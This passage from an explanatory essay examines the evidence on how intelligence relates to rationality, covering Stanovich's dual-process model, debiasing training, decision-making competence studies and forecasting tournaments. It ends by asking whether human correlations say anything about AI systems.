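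The main limitation is that Bates measured rationality only with problems like the bat and ball. These make up just one of the CART's 20 subtests, and it is among those most closely related to intelligence. The twins answered no questions about framing, overconfidence, myside bias or the value of waiting for a reward, so we can't tell from the study whether those skills also fall under general intelligence. Even the tests that Burgoyne and colleagues used were less closely related to general intelligence than the CRT, with loadings of 0.45, 0.31 and 0.20 on their general factor. Correcting for noise raises these to about 0.54, 0.46 and 0.25, but would also raise the CRT's loading.

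Still, Stanovich can't dismiss the result as being about one arbitrary subtest. He argues that intelligence tests miss the tendency to question an intuitive answer, and the CRT has for years been the standard measure of that tendency. If the CRT is mostly an intelligence test, then either intelligence tests already capture much of the tendency or the CRT is a poor measure of it. If it is a poor measure, researchers would need to re-examine the many studies that used it to show the importance of reflection.

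### A sum of unlike skills

In the interview with Beautiful Minds, Stanovich argues that the search for a rationality factor rests on a mistake about what kind of concept rationality is. Psychologists distinguish between reflective and formative constructs. A reflective construct is a common cause of the things researchers measure. If general intelligence is reflective, it raises people's scores on both vocabulary and matrices tests, and one good test can replace another. A formative construct is one that researchers build from its parts. Stanovich's example is life stress, which people may measure by counting job losses, divorces, illnesses and deaths in the family. A divorce adds to someone's stress score, but nobody expects it to come with a death in the family, and leaving divorce out would change what the score means.

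Stanovich thinks rationality is formative, meaning that it is made up of separate skills. Reasoning well about probability, staying consistent when the wording changes and knowing the limits of one's knowledge require different learned rules, and people fail at them for different reasons. He therefore sees no reason to expect one factor and warns against putting all the skills into the "washing machine" of factor analysis, though he doesn't object to analysing a single skill this way. He puts the latent correlation between intelligence and a few probabilistic reasoning tasks at 0.50 to 0.60, in both his own work and that of Burgoyne and colleagues.

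This reply fits the evidence fairly well, although it could look like a way to protect the theory from unfavorable results, since a formative construct doesn't need its parts to correlate. Researchers often find several factors or a weak one, and the most coherent factor, found by Burgoyne and colleagues, came mainly from two similar tests of probability.

The CART's subtests correlate about 0.23 with one another on average, by the calculation in the previous section, while ordinary cognitive tests correlate about 0.30. That difference is smaller than one would expect between a collection of unrelated skills and a unified ability. But much of the 0.23 comes from intelligence. If each subtest correlates 0.36 with cognitive ability, ability alone would produce correlations of 0.36² = 0.13 between them, and more if the ability measure was too narrow. The other 0.10 or so could come from education,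 effort or familiarity with this kind of question. Stanovich can accept all of this, because the parts of a formative construct don't have to correlate but may, as divorce and job loss probably do.

The contrast with intelligence is also less sharp if g itself only summarises several overlapping processes, as Kovacs and Conway propose.

If Stanovich is right about rationality, however, "the correlation between intelligence and rationality" has no definite value. Any overall score requires a decision about which skills to include and how much each one counts. For a weighted total,

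r(total, IQ) = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ / SD(total),

where wᵢ is the weight of skill i, rᵢ is its correlation with IQ, and SD(total) is the standard deviation of the weighted total. Suppose that there are only two skills, one that correlates 0.50 with IQ, like probabilistic reasoning, and one that correlates 0.06, like temporal discounting, and that they correlate 0.03 with each other. With equal weights, the total correlates 0.39 with IQ. If the first skill counts three times as much as the second, the correlation is 0.49, and if the second counts three times as much as the first, it is 0.21. In a reflective model, the data would favour the tests that best measure the common cause. In a formative model, the weights depend on how important someone thinks each skill is, and no correlation can settle that.

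A different set of weights would give a different number, so critics can't use the CART's 0.695 to show that rationality is mostly intelligence, and Stanovich's supporters can't use 0.3 to show that it mostly isn't. The 0.3 describes a typical single task, and the 0.54 describes what three particular tests have in common. Neither is an estimate of how closely intelligence is related to rationality as a whole.

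Vervaeke's argument depends on a general factor of reasoning, but Stanovich, whose research Vervaeke relies on, now denies that one exists. Without such a factor, Vervaeke has to make the case separately for each skill.

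## Why can an intelligent person reason badly?

If rationality is a collection of skills, an intelligent person can lack some of them. Stanovich says this happens mainly because people either don't use the thinking ability they have or never learned the rules a problem requires. He explains both with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types.

### Two types of processing

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 1 processing as autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without help from higher-level control and with little demand on working memory. For example, a fluent reader who sees the word "dog" can't help reading it. Emotional reactions, learned associations and well-practised rules can all work this way, so the category covers many processes that have little else in common. Popular accounts describe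 Type 1 processing as fast, effortless and prone to error, and Type 2 processing as slow, effortful and usually right, but Evans and Stanovich reject these descriptions as definitions.

The defining feature of Type 2 processing is that it lets people keep hypothetical ideas apart from their beliefs about the world. A child who pretends a banana is a telephone still knows it is a banana. An adult who asks "what if the ball cost 10 cents?" must likewise work with that idea without believing it. Stanovich calls this cognitive decoupling. It puts a heavy load on working memory, and in the interview with Beautiful Minds he conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure the ability to sustain it.

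Speed and effort usually correlate with this distinction but don't define it. Someone who applies a rule consciously but hastily is still using Type 2 processing. The type of processing also doesn't determine whether the answer is right. Evans and Stanovich think intuition works well in "benign" environments, where familiar cues are reliable and nobody is exploiting them. A supermarket that arranges its shelves to trigger purchases is a more hostile environment. People can also use Type 2 processing to defend a bad answer, as when they choose the wrong cards in the card task and then justify their choice by appealing to logic.

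### The three-part model

Stanovich also divides Type 2 processing into two levels, so his model has three parts. The parts are levels of control, not separate organs, though he calls them "minds".

The autonomous mind is the source of Type 1 processing. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back a response and simulate alternatives. Tests of fluid intelligence measure this capacity. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and general habits of thought, such as collecting information before deciding, looking for other points of view and matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence. Psychologists measure these habits with questionnaires about thinking dispositions.

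In this model, a person's dispositions affect whether they question a first answer, and their intelligence affects how well they can work out a better one. Someone who can keep five possibilities in mind may still not look for a second one. An IQ test hides this weakness because the examiner tells people what to do and asks them to do their best.

The model shows how someone could be intelligent without being rational, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Stanovich also assumes that people have few continuous differences in the autonomous mind, which is debatable. If intelligent people also have better intuitions, some of the benefit of intelligence appears in the autonomous mind, where the model allows for little of it.

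### Four steps from 10 cents to 5 cents

In their 2008 paper, Stanovich and West proposed a framework for predicting which biases intelligence should reduce. The first requirement is mindware, a term that the cognitive scientist David Perkins coined for the rules, knowledge and strategies people must retrieve from memory to think rationally. For the bat-and-ball problem, the mindware is some simple algebra. If the ball costs x dollars, then

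x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

Someone could also check the first answer by adding $0.10 and $1.10. The table applies the framework to this problem and separates the decision to override the first answer from the effort of sustaining the override.

| Step | What failure looks like | Should intelligence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Having the mindware | The person can't set up the equation or check a guess, so 10 cents is the best they can do | Indirectly, because intelligent people tend to learn more |
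| Noticing the conflict | The person knows the arithmetic but never suspects that 10 cents is wrong | Not much, unless the task contains a warning |
| Overriding the first answer | The person has a doubt but writes down 10 cents anyway | Somewhat, though it also depends on their willingness to act on the doubt |
| Sustaining the override | The person gets as far as 2x = 0.10, loses track of the 2 and ends up back at 10 cents | Yes, especially if the calculation is long |

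In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich sorts errors into two broad classes, mindware problems and miserly processing. The first step concerns mindware and the other three concern processing. But the steps aren't independent, because someone who lacks the mindware has no better answer to conflict with their first one. Confidence can also prevent people from noticing a conflict. Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

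The framework implies that intelligence will make little difference when most people fail at a step that doesn't depend on it. As an invented example, suppose that 95 percent of people have the mindware, 30 percent of those notice the conflict, and 90 percent of those who notice it try to override their first answer. If more intelligent people then always finish the calculation and less intelligent people finish it 80 percent of the time, 26 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second will succeed. If a warning raises the share who notice the conflict to 90 percent, the success rates rise to 77 and 62 percent, and the gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

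This fits the finding that instructions to reason logically mainly help more able people. Results from the cognitive reflection test (CRT) fit less well. *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?* (Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether working memory capacity, which is closely related to fluid intelligence, helps more when people answer slowly or have read a warning about the tempting answers. The first study gave some support to the prediction about slow answers, but a second study meant to confirm it gave none. Neither study found that capacity helped more after a warning.

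Working memory capacity did predict CRT scores in general, but these null results make it less likely that intelligent people do well on the CRT mainly because they are better at correcting a bad first answer. The results don't refute the framework, because a difference between two effects is harder to detect than either effect alone.

### Missing and contaminated mindware

A person with a mindware gap has never learned a rule, or hasn't learned it well enough to use it. For example, someone who has never heard of control groups may think a treatment works because most patients who received it recovered. In the Scientific American article, Stanovich argues that intelligent people can go through school without being taught probabilistic or scientific reasoning. He puts the correlation between IQ and having sufficient mindware at 0.25 to 0.35. That is only slightly higher than his range for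 avoiding miserly processing, so we can't tell from these correlations which kind of problem causes more errors.

Contaminated mindware is acquired knowledge or belief that makes a person's thinking worse. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of Stanovich's work, describes it as mindware that leads to harmful actions and resists critical evaluation. Stanovich and West give astrology as an example. A person with a mindware gap needs to learn something, but a believer in astrology already has an elaborate system for interpreting events, and teaching them statistics doesn't remove that system.

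Stanovich explains the spread of such beliefs with memetics, the theory that ideas spread somewhat as genes do. A belief can become common because something about it leads people to adopt and repeat it, whether or not it is true or helps them. If no observation could count against the belief, experience won't correct it. In the interview with Beautiful Minds, Stanovich says that people who hold such beliefs have "too much mindware", and he doubts that lessons in logic or probability would help them much.

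*A Taxonomy of Bias* suggests that contaminated mindware may appeal to people with high IQs at least as much as to others. It cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with very high IQ scores, in which 44 percent believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms and 56 percent in visits by extraterrestrials. A high IQ therefore doesn't rule out such beliefs, but the survey is weak evidence about intelligent people in general, because people choose to join Mensa and one club may not be typical of the society. On the CART, people with higher cognitive ability were less likely to believe conspiracy theories, so intelligence seems to give some protection against at least that kind of belief.

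Showing that a belief is contaminated is also harder than showing that 10 cents is the wrong answer. Stanovich himself points out that real conspiracies happen regularly, so a rational person will sometimes suspect one. A psychologist has to examine the evidence for a belief before calling it contaminated, and can't rely on how strange it sounds.

### What training can change

Training studies help show which step causes the errors. If people mostly know how to solve the bat-and-ball problem but fail to notice their mistake, telling them they are wrong should help a lot. If they lack the method or can't recall it, they need an explanation.

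Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, gave half of their participants feedback on whether their answers to bat-and-ball problems were correct. On average, the feedback didn't significantly improve accuracy beyond what repeating the problems did. The few people who did improve had slowed down more on problems with a tempting wrong answer even before the feedback, which suggests they had sensed the conflict. They also thought for longer after learning that they were wrong.

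This seems to contradict the study by Meyer and colleagues, in which scores rose when people got a second try. But those people could go back to the same problems and rule out their first answers. The average person still got about half of the problems wrong, so failure to notice the error can't have been the only obstacle.

An explanation seems to work much better. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) explained the logic of the bat-and-ball problem to participants, using a few practice problems. They tested people before and after the training with a two-response procedure. Participants first answered under time pressure while doing a second task that occupied their working memory. They then saw the problem again and answered with no time limit. In two of the three studies, accuracy rose after the training even on the hurried first answers, and most participants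 got the problem right from the start. The third study found that the improvement lasted at least two months.

A short lesson is very unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, so most of these people must already have had enough ability but lacked a method they could readily use. This supports Stanovich's view that intelligence isn't enough for good reasoning, but it also suggests that mindware matters more on this problem than he implies when he presents the wrong answer as a sign of miserly thinking.

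The training doesn't work for everybody. According to *Boosting debiasing*, a sizeable group of people remain biased after a single session, which is why that project tried repeated training with 120 adults. The result also doesn't show that people become better reasoners in general, because Boissin and colleagues taught and tested the same kind of problem. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues added base-rate problems and the conjunction fallacy in a study of 147 native French speakers, but their training covered all three tasks. To show a general improvement, researchers would have to test people on biases the training didn't cover, preferably in ordinary decisions where nothing signals that a lesson applies.

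### When the first answer is the right one

The psychologist Wim De Neys has spent years collecting evidence against the four-step account's claim that a good reasoner starts with the wrong answer and corrects it. On various tasks, De Neys and colleagues found that people are sensitive to the conflict between a tempting answer and the normative one even when they give the tempting one. For example, they may take longer than on a version of the problem without a conflict. This suggests that many people have a "logical intuition" alongside the misleading one, and that the stronger of the two becomes their first answer.

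If so, people may completely miss conflicts less often than the second step of the framework suggests. But a person can react to a conflict without recognising its cause, and a faint doubt may not make them reconsider. An average slowdown across a group also doesn't show that everyone in it felt the conflict.

Thompson and colleagues tested whether more able people have better intuitions. Their method was similar to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red". Reading the word interferes with naming the colour more than the reverse, because reading is more automatic. In the first experiment, 112 students judged 64 arguments, sometimes by whether the conclusion followed and sometimes by whether it was believable. In one problem, the premises are that all cannons are "pooblings" and that no pooblings are weapons. The conclusion, that some cannons are weapons,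 is believable but doesn't follow.

If believability always comes to mind first and logic takes effort, then logic shouldn't interfere with judging believability. This was roughly true of the least able quarter of students, who judged believability better than logic when the two conflicted. More able students judged logic better, and found it harder to ignore the logic than to ignore their beliefs.

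The second experiment used 224 students and problems that pitted a base rate against a stereotype. Half the students had to answer within five seconds, and the pattern was the same with and without the deadline. Thompson and colleagues conclude that for more able people, logic and probability are the more intuitive basis for an answer, at least on problems like these. They also cite an earlier study by Thompson and Johnson (2014), in which IQ was related to the accuracy of people's quick first answers as well as their considered ones.

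This result has several limits. The "ability" score combined an intelligence test with numeracy, the CRT and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, so the students in the top group differed in more than intelligence. The problems were fairly easy, and Thompson and colleagues don't expect the same pattern on difficult ones. The deadline may also have been less strict than it sounds. Students spent 15 seconds reading the parts of each problem before the clock started, which gave some of them time to work out both answers.

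Stanovich's account can explain these findings. In the interview with Beautiful Minds, he says that people can practise a normative rule until it becomes automatic, after which it can immediately prevail over the tempting answer. On this view, intelligence often helps years before the test, when a person is learning the rule. The training study fits this explanation, because people who had just learned the method no longer needed to correct themselves.

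Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, describes a study of more than 300 French students by Laura Charbit and colleagues. In one problem, a group contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and a randomly chosen member is funny. Most people first think this person is a clown, but clowns would have to be 199 times as likely as accountants to be funny for the odds to be even. Among 12-year-olds, cognitive ability was not significantly related to performance, and extra time didn't help. Among 17-year-olds, those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to correct a wrong first answer, but not much more likely to start with the right one. In studies of adults, people with higher ability are also more likely to be right the first time.

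This looks like a skill that becomes automatic with practice. However, Charbit and colleagues compared different people at two ages, and they dropped the bat-and-ball problem because too few students in either group could solve it. The adult results come from other studies.

According to Beucler (2026), some researchers go further and conclude that good reasoners may stand out mainly because their first intuitions are correct, and less because they correct bad ones. This seems plausible for short, familiar problems. On longer or unfamiliar ones, people can't rely on practice, so the capacity to hold several possibilities in mind should matter more.

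### Are there really two types?

Critics have often attacked dual-process theory because the features it assigns to each type of thinking don't always occur together. Some fast processes are conscious, and some automatic ones follow rules. Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that six either-or features give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, of which a two-type theory would allow only two.

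Stanovich replies that these critics are attacking an early version of the theory. By the late 1990s there were about a dozen dual-process theories, and he and others listed the features that various authors had mentioned to show what the theories had in common. They never meant that all the features must go together. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* gives the same answer, as do Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. Stanovich, Evans and Thompson co-wrote the 2018 paper, so even researchers who disagree about how intuition works defended the distinction together. This reply answers the objection about features, although Evans and Stanovich admit that their earlier attempts to group the theories together contributed to the confusion.

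A narrower definition raises other problems. *Why It Matters* (2013) argues that Type 2 processes may also start automatically, but differ from Type 1 processes in needing working memory to finish. But a process can need a lot of working memory or only a little, which sounds more like a difference of degree than of type. *Only One?* (2013) goes further and argues that Evans and Stanovich's model ends up looking much like the single-process theory they oppose.

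Evans and Stanovich draw much of their evidence for two types of mental process from belief bias. In three experiments from 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They accepted 89 percent of valid conclusions when these were believable and 56 percent when they were not. For invalid conclusions, the figures were 71 and 10 percent. Both logic and belief influenced the answers, but Evans and Stanovich agree with their critics that this needn't mean there are two types of process.

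They put more weight on what happens when people have to hurry or remember something else at the same time. If these demands only made the task harder, people should guess more, and the effects of both logic and belief should shrink. Instead, accuracy falls and belief bias grows, as expected if the demands mainly disrupt a separate, effortful process. Yet in the second experiment by Thompson and colleagues, the deadline lowered performance by about 5 percent whether or not the two answers conflicted. Their problems were easier, so the two results may be compatible, but time pressure doesn't separate two types of processing on every task.

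Stanovich's explanation of why intelligent people reason badly doesn't depend much on how this dispute ends. Even if all thinking is one kind of process that varies in effort, a person who is able to solve a problem may still not be inclined to question their first answer, or may not have learned the rule that would correct it.

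## Does rationality predict anything that intelligence does not?

If rationality tests measure something useful that intelligence tests don't, they should help predict how people's decisions turn out, even among equally intelligent people. Psychologists call this added predictive power incremental validity. Researchers can look for it without settling whether rationality is one ability or many, because a set of different skills could still predict who goes bankrupt.

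The usual method takes the part of the rationality score that the intelligence score can't predict, and correlates it with the outcome. If R is the rationality test, I the intelligence test and O the outcome, this semi-partial correlation is

r(added) = (r_RO − r_IO × r_RI) / √(1 − r_RI²).

If the rationality test correlates 0.30 with the outcome, the intelligence test correlates 0.25 with it, and the two tests correlate 0.61 with each other, then the part of the rationality score that the intelligence test does not predict would correlate 0.186 with the outcome. Squaring that correlation shows that the rationality test would explain 3.5 percent of the variance in the outcome beyond what the intelligence test explains.

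### Bankruptcies, evictions and sunburn

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tried this in their 2007 study of decision-making competence, using six tasks that they describe in *Decision-Making Competence* (2020). In one, people apply a given rule, such as picking the DVD player with the highest average rating. In another, they judge how likely various events are, and score well if their answers obey the laws of probability. Three more cover framing, overconfidence and knowing what one's peers find acceptable. The last is about sunk costs. Someone has paid $100 towards a $200 ring and can't get the money back, when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. The person should switch shops and save $10, because the $100 is gone either way.

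The researchers gave the battery to 360 adults from the Pittsburgh area, aged 18 to 88, and asked them about 41 bad outcomes over the past ten years, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. Most items came with a filter question to check whether the outcome was possible for that person, such as whether they had taken a plane before asking if they had missed a flight. Each person's score was based on the percentage of possible bad outcomes that had happened to them.

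People who did better on the decision-making tasks reported fewer bad outcomes. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues write that the link remained after they controlled for scores on Raven's matrices and a reading test, as well as socio-economic status and demographics. This is evidence against the claim that decision-making competence is redundant with general ability.

A re-analysis of the same sample, *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015), examined each of the 41 outcomes separately and found that 33 were more common in the lower-scoring half. Two outcomes, having had over $5,000 of credit card debt and having got lost while driving, were significantly more common among high scorers. Decision-making seemed to matter most for eviction, quitting a job within a week, suspension from school, repeated speeding tickets and foreclosure.

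All of this relies on people's own reports. A wish to look good can't easily explain the link, because it wouldn't raise people's scores on the tasks. Poverty is a more serious alternative explanation, because scores on the battery correlated 0.52 with socio-economic status, and poorer people face harder choices and have less money to repair a mistake. The researchers controlled for status, but only roughly, since they judged it by which community organisation had recruited each person.

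### Before and after controlling for ability

*Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) used data from a long-running study of young people, many of whose fathers had a history of substance abuse. At age 19, 524 participants took a youth version of the battery, and at 30, 214 participants took the adult version. The table gives some of the correlations between their scores and risky behaviour. A negative correlation means that people with higher scores did less of it.

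| Behaviour | Competence at 19 | Same, controlling for ability | Competence at 30 | Same, controlling for ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency at 14 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Number of sexual partners at 16 | −0.29 | −0.16 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Cannabis use at 19 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Cannabis use at 22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Controlling for ability removes about half of each correlation, and often more. In the last column, only the figure for sexual partners is still statistically significant. The largest remaining correlation in the table, 0.16, adds less than 3 percent to the explained variance. By Funder and Ozer's comparisons, a correlation of that size is about as strong as the link between ibuprofen and pain relief, so it isn't negligible. Delinquency or having several partners may not show bad decision-making, and the researchers grant that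 such behaviour can fit a person's own beliefs and values.

Most of the behaviour also came before the test, so the test did not predict it. Only the reports of alcohol and cannabis use at 22 came after the test at 19, and neither was significantly related to the test score after controlling for ability. Getting into trouble at 14 might have held back a teenager's decision-making, or a difficult home might have caused both the trouble and the poorer decision-making. After controlling for ability, competence at 19 correlated more strongly with living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood as a child (−0.21) than with any of the behaviours.

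The scores do reflect something lasting. Competence at 19 correlated 0.50 with competence at 30, and 0.33 after the control for ability.

That control was weak, however. It consisted of a vocabulary test and a set of reasoning and self-control tasks that participants had taken at about age 11, some 19 years before the adult battery. When the measure of intelligence is poor, a rationality test can seem to add something even if it measures nothing but intelligence. Suppose that true intelligence correlates 0.30 with good outcomes, 0.60 with the rationality test and 0.70 with a childhood ability test, and that the three have nothing else in common. The rationality test then correlates 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 with the outcome, the ability test correlates 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 with it, and the two tests correlate 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 with each other. The formula gives

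(0.18 − 0.21 × 0.42) / √(1 − 0.42²) = 0.092 / 0.908 = 0.10.

The true added value in this example is zero, yet the leftover correlation is about as large as most of those in the table. Noise in the rationality test, by contrast, makes real added value look smaller, but probably not by much here, because the overall scores had reliabilities of about 0.8.

### Consistent shoppers and household wealth

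Economists measure rationality purely by consistency, checking whether a person's choices could all serve the same preferences. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and the shopper spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. Each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for £8. If the shopper's tastes haven't changed and more fruit is better than less, no utility function fits both purchases.

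The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids such reversals, including those that run through several purchases. An index from 0 to 1 measures how badly someone breaks the axiom, based on how much all the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. The shopper's index is 0.80, because with only £8 to spend, the shopper could not in either case have bought the other basket and had money left over.

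*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) applied this to Dutch households. 1,182 adults divided points between two accounts 25 times, at a different exchange rate each time, knowing that a computer would pay out one of the accounts at random. The average index was 0.88. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker was one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19 percent more wealth.

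Wealth is a more impressive outcome than a questionnaire about mishaps, although it was also self-reported. Its link with consistency held when Choi and colleagues controlled for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. But the study's only usable measure of intelligence was the three-question CRT, which correlated 0.19 with consistency. Many people hadn't taken it, and the researchers gave them the average score. Judging by Glöckner and Jekel's seven-question version, three questions have a reliability of only about 0.50. Controlling for the CRT weakened the link somewhat, and controlling for a full intelligence test might have weakened it much more.

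Consistency is also a weak test of rationality, because someone who puts every point in the first account, however expensive it is, gets a perfect index. Choi and colleagues computed a stricter index that penalises this, and the average fell to 0.73. The stricter index did not help predict wealth once they controlled for the ordinary one. They suspect it is just a noisier measure of the same ability.

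### Slips and strategic mistakes

In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) tested whether consistent people do better in a game. Their 256 participants took a short version of Raven's matrices and the two-account task, which the researchers scored with the stricter kind of index. Participants then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with people from the same quarter of the consistency ranking, but did not know they had been grouped this way. Each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another. A player who defects on a cooperating partner therefore gains 2 points in that round, but loses 23 in every later round if both defect from then on.

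Consistency didn't predict who cooperated in the first round. By the later games, though, the most consistent quarter of participants cooperated almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for everyone else, and earned more as a result.

To explain the gap, the researchers estimated which strategy each player was following and how often they departed from it. One such strategy is tit for tat, which means copying the partner's last move. Defecting when the strategy calls for cooperation is an action error, a slip in carrying it out. Losing track of whether it is time to cooperate or retaliate is a transition error. In the second half of the session, the most consistent quarter of players made action errors 2.4 percent of the time and the others 8.5 percent. An earlier experiment by Eugenio Proto and colleagues (2022), which grouped players by intelligence, found that intelligence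 helped mainly by reducing transition errors. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that rationality helps people carry out a strategy and intelligence helps them keep track of it.

The data don't fit this division of labour neatly. The most consistent players also made fewer transition errors in the second half, at 1.8 percent compared with 3.8 percent for less consistent players. In the first half, they made both kinds of error about a third less often. The contrast with intelligence also depends on comparing two separate experiments. The researchers describe consistency and intelligence as mildly correlated, but their main comparisons of cooperation and errors don't adjust for Raven's scores, so intelligence may explain some of the consistent players' advantage. And because consistent players played only with each other, we can't tell how much each one gained from their own consistency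 and how much from having reliable partners.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting avoids both self-reports and arguments about norms, since events show who was right. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people through two years of a tournament that an American intelligence research agency had organised. The forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The researchers scored them by squared error. If someone gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is

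(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125,

where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have earned 0.53, and the average forecaster earned 0.30. Skill was stable, with a reliability of 0.88 across questions, so there was something to predict.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
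| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to weigh evidence without favouring one's own side, and many researchers regard it as central to rationality. It predicted accuracy less than half as well as intelligence did. When Mellers and colleagues entered it alongside intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, it was no longer a significant predictor. In a fuller model it had a small effect of 0.07, compared with 0.24 for intelligence.

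The measure was a seven-item questionnaire, and people who agree that one should consider opposing evidence don't always do it. Still, correcting for the questionnaire's reliability of 0.65 raises the correlation only to 0.12. The forecasters were also unusually open-minded by their own account, averaging 5.9 out of 7, and unusually able, with CRT scores close to those of MIT students. The narrow range of their scores lowers both correlations.

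The comparison also depends on what counts as intelligence. Mellers and colleagues included the CRT in their intelligence score, whereas Stanovich includes problems of the same kind in his test of rationality. Counting the CRT as a measure of rationality instead would make rationality look like a better predictor without changing anything about the forecasters.

The best predictor was how often people revised their forecasts. Revising often takes effort and lets people use later news, so it does not measure rationality alone. Frequent updaters had no advantage on their first forecasts.

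The training result is the easiest to interpret, because the researchers assigned people to training at random. The training taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for wishful thinking. Trained and untrained forecasters were about equally intelligent (training and Raven's scores had a correlation of 0.02), so intelligence can't explain why the trained ones did better. Their advantage, a correlation of 0.17, is equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation if the groups were of equal size. This supports Stanovich's claim that learned rules matter in their own right, at least for the kind of problem the training covered.

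## Does a correlation among people tell us anything about machines?

All the evidence on the 0.3 correlation comes from people. To reach a conclusion about AI, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Among people, intelligence and rationality correlate only weakly, at about 0.3.
2. So a mind can have a lot of intelligence without much rationality.
3. AI developers are making their systems more intelligent, and intelligence alone doesn't supply rationality.
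4. So we should expect AI systems that are highly intelligent and often irrational.

Vervaeke reaches this conclusion in Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a conversation recorded around the start of 2024. He says that intelligence accounts for "maybe 30% of the variance" in rationality. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.55, about what Stanovich and West found for their combined score. A correlation of 0.3 would account for 9 percent of the variance.

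But most of his argument about AI doesn't need a number. It goes more like this:

1. No agent can check all the information that might bear on a problem, so an intelligent agent has to ignore most of it.
2. Sometimes it ignores what it needed, so the processes that make it intelligent also make it prone to self-deception.
3. Rationality is the higher-order capacity to notice and correct this, and it requires the agent to care about the truth.
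4. AI systems don't care about the truth, or about anything else.
5. So as they become more intelligent, their capacity for self-deception grows and they have no means of correcting it.

The two arguments need different evidence. The statistical argument applies a correlation measured in people to machines. Vervaeke argues causally that an explanation of human irrationality also holds for machines.

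### Why the number doesn't carry over

The 0.3 correlation between intelligence and rationality describes how people differ from one another. It doesn't establish that making a system more intelligent would make it more rational, because two traits can be correlated across people even if raising one doesn't raise the other. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

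In three hypothetical populations, intelligence and rationality correlate at 0.30 for different reasons. In each population, an engineer raises the intelligence of someone average in both traits by 10 standard deviations, leaving everything else alone.

| Why the two correlate | Correlation | Change in rationality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Each standard deviation of intelligence improves reasoning by 0.30 | 0.30 | +3 |
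| Schooling correlates 0.55 with both, and intelligence has no effect of its own | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Schooling correlates 0.71 with intelligence and improves reasoning by 0.71, but intelligence itself worsens reasoning by 0.20, because people use it to defend their mistakes | 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.30 | −2 |

The result is someone more rational than 99.9 percent of people in the first population, provided the effect stays linear that far, but less rational than about 98 percent of people in the third. Measuring the correlation more precisely wouldn't tell us which population we live in. To find out, psychologists would need something like Stanovich's imaginary memory pill, which changes intelligence and nothing else.

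People also have a lot in common, and a correlation can't show the effect of something that doesn't vary. Among house fires, the oxygen content of the air hardly correlates with the damage, because it is about the same in every house, yet no house would burn without oxygen. If everyone cares about the truth to some extent, studies of people may miss how much good reasoning depends on that concern. A machine that lacked it could then reason far worse than the correlation suggests, which would support Vervaeke's view. But the same point can also favour machines. If some feature of the human brain gives everyone a certain bias, the bias will seem unrelated to intelligence, and a machine without that feature may not have the bias.

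Abilities that correlate strongly among people can occur separately in machines. Scores on the verbal and math sections of the SAT have a correlation of 0.72, according to Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. But a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than almost anyone and has no verbal ability.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems in general to have unfamiliar combinations of strengths and weaknesses. They use "strange intelligence" to mean a mixture of superhuman ability and surprising errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. A high IQ score may be a sign of broader abilities in people, because those abilities tend to go together in our species, but in a machine it may show little more than skill at IQ tests.

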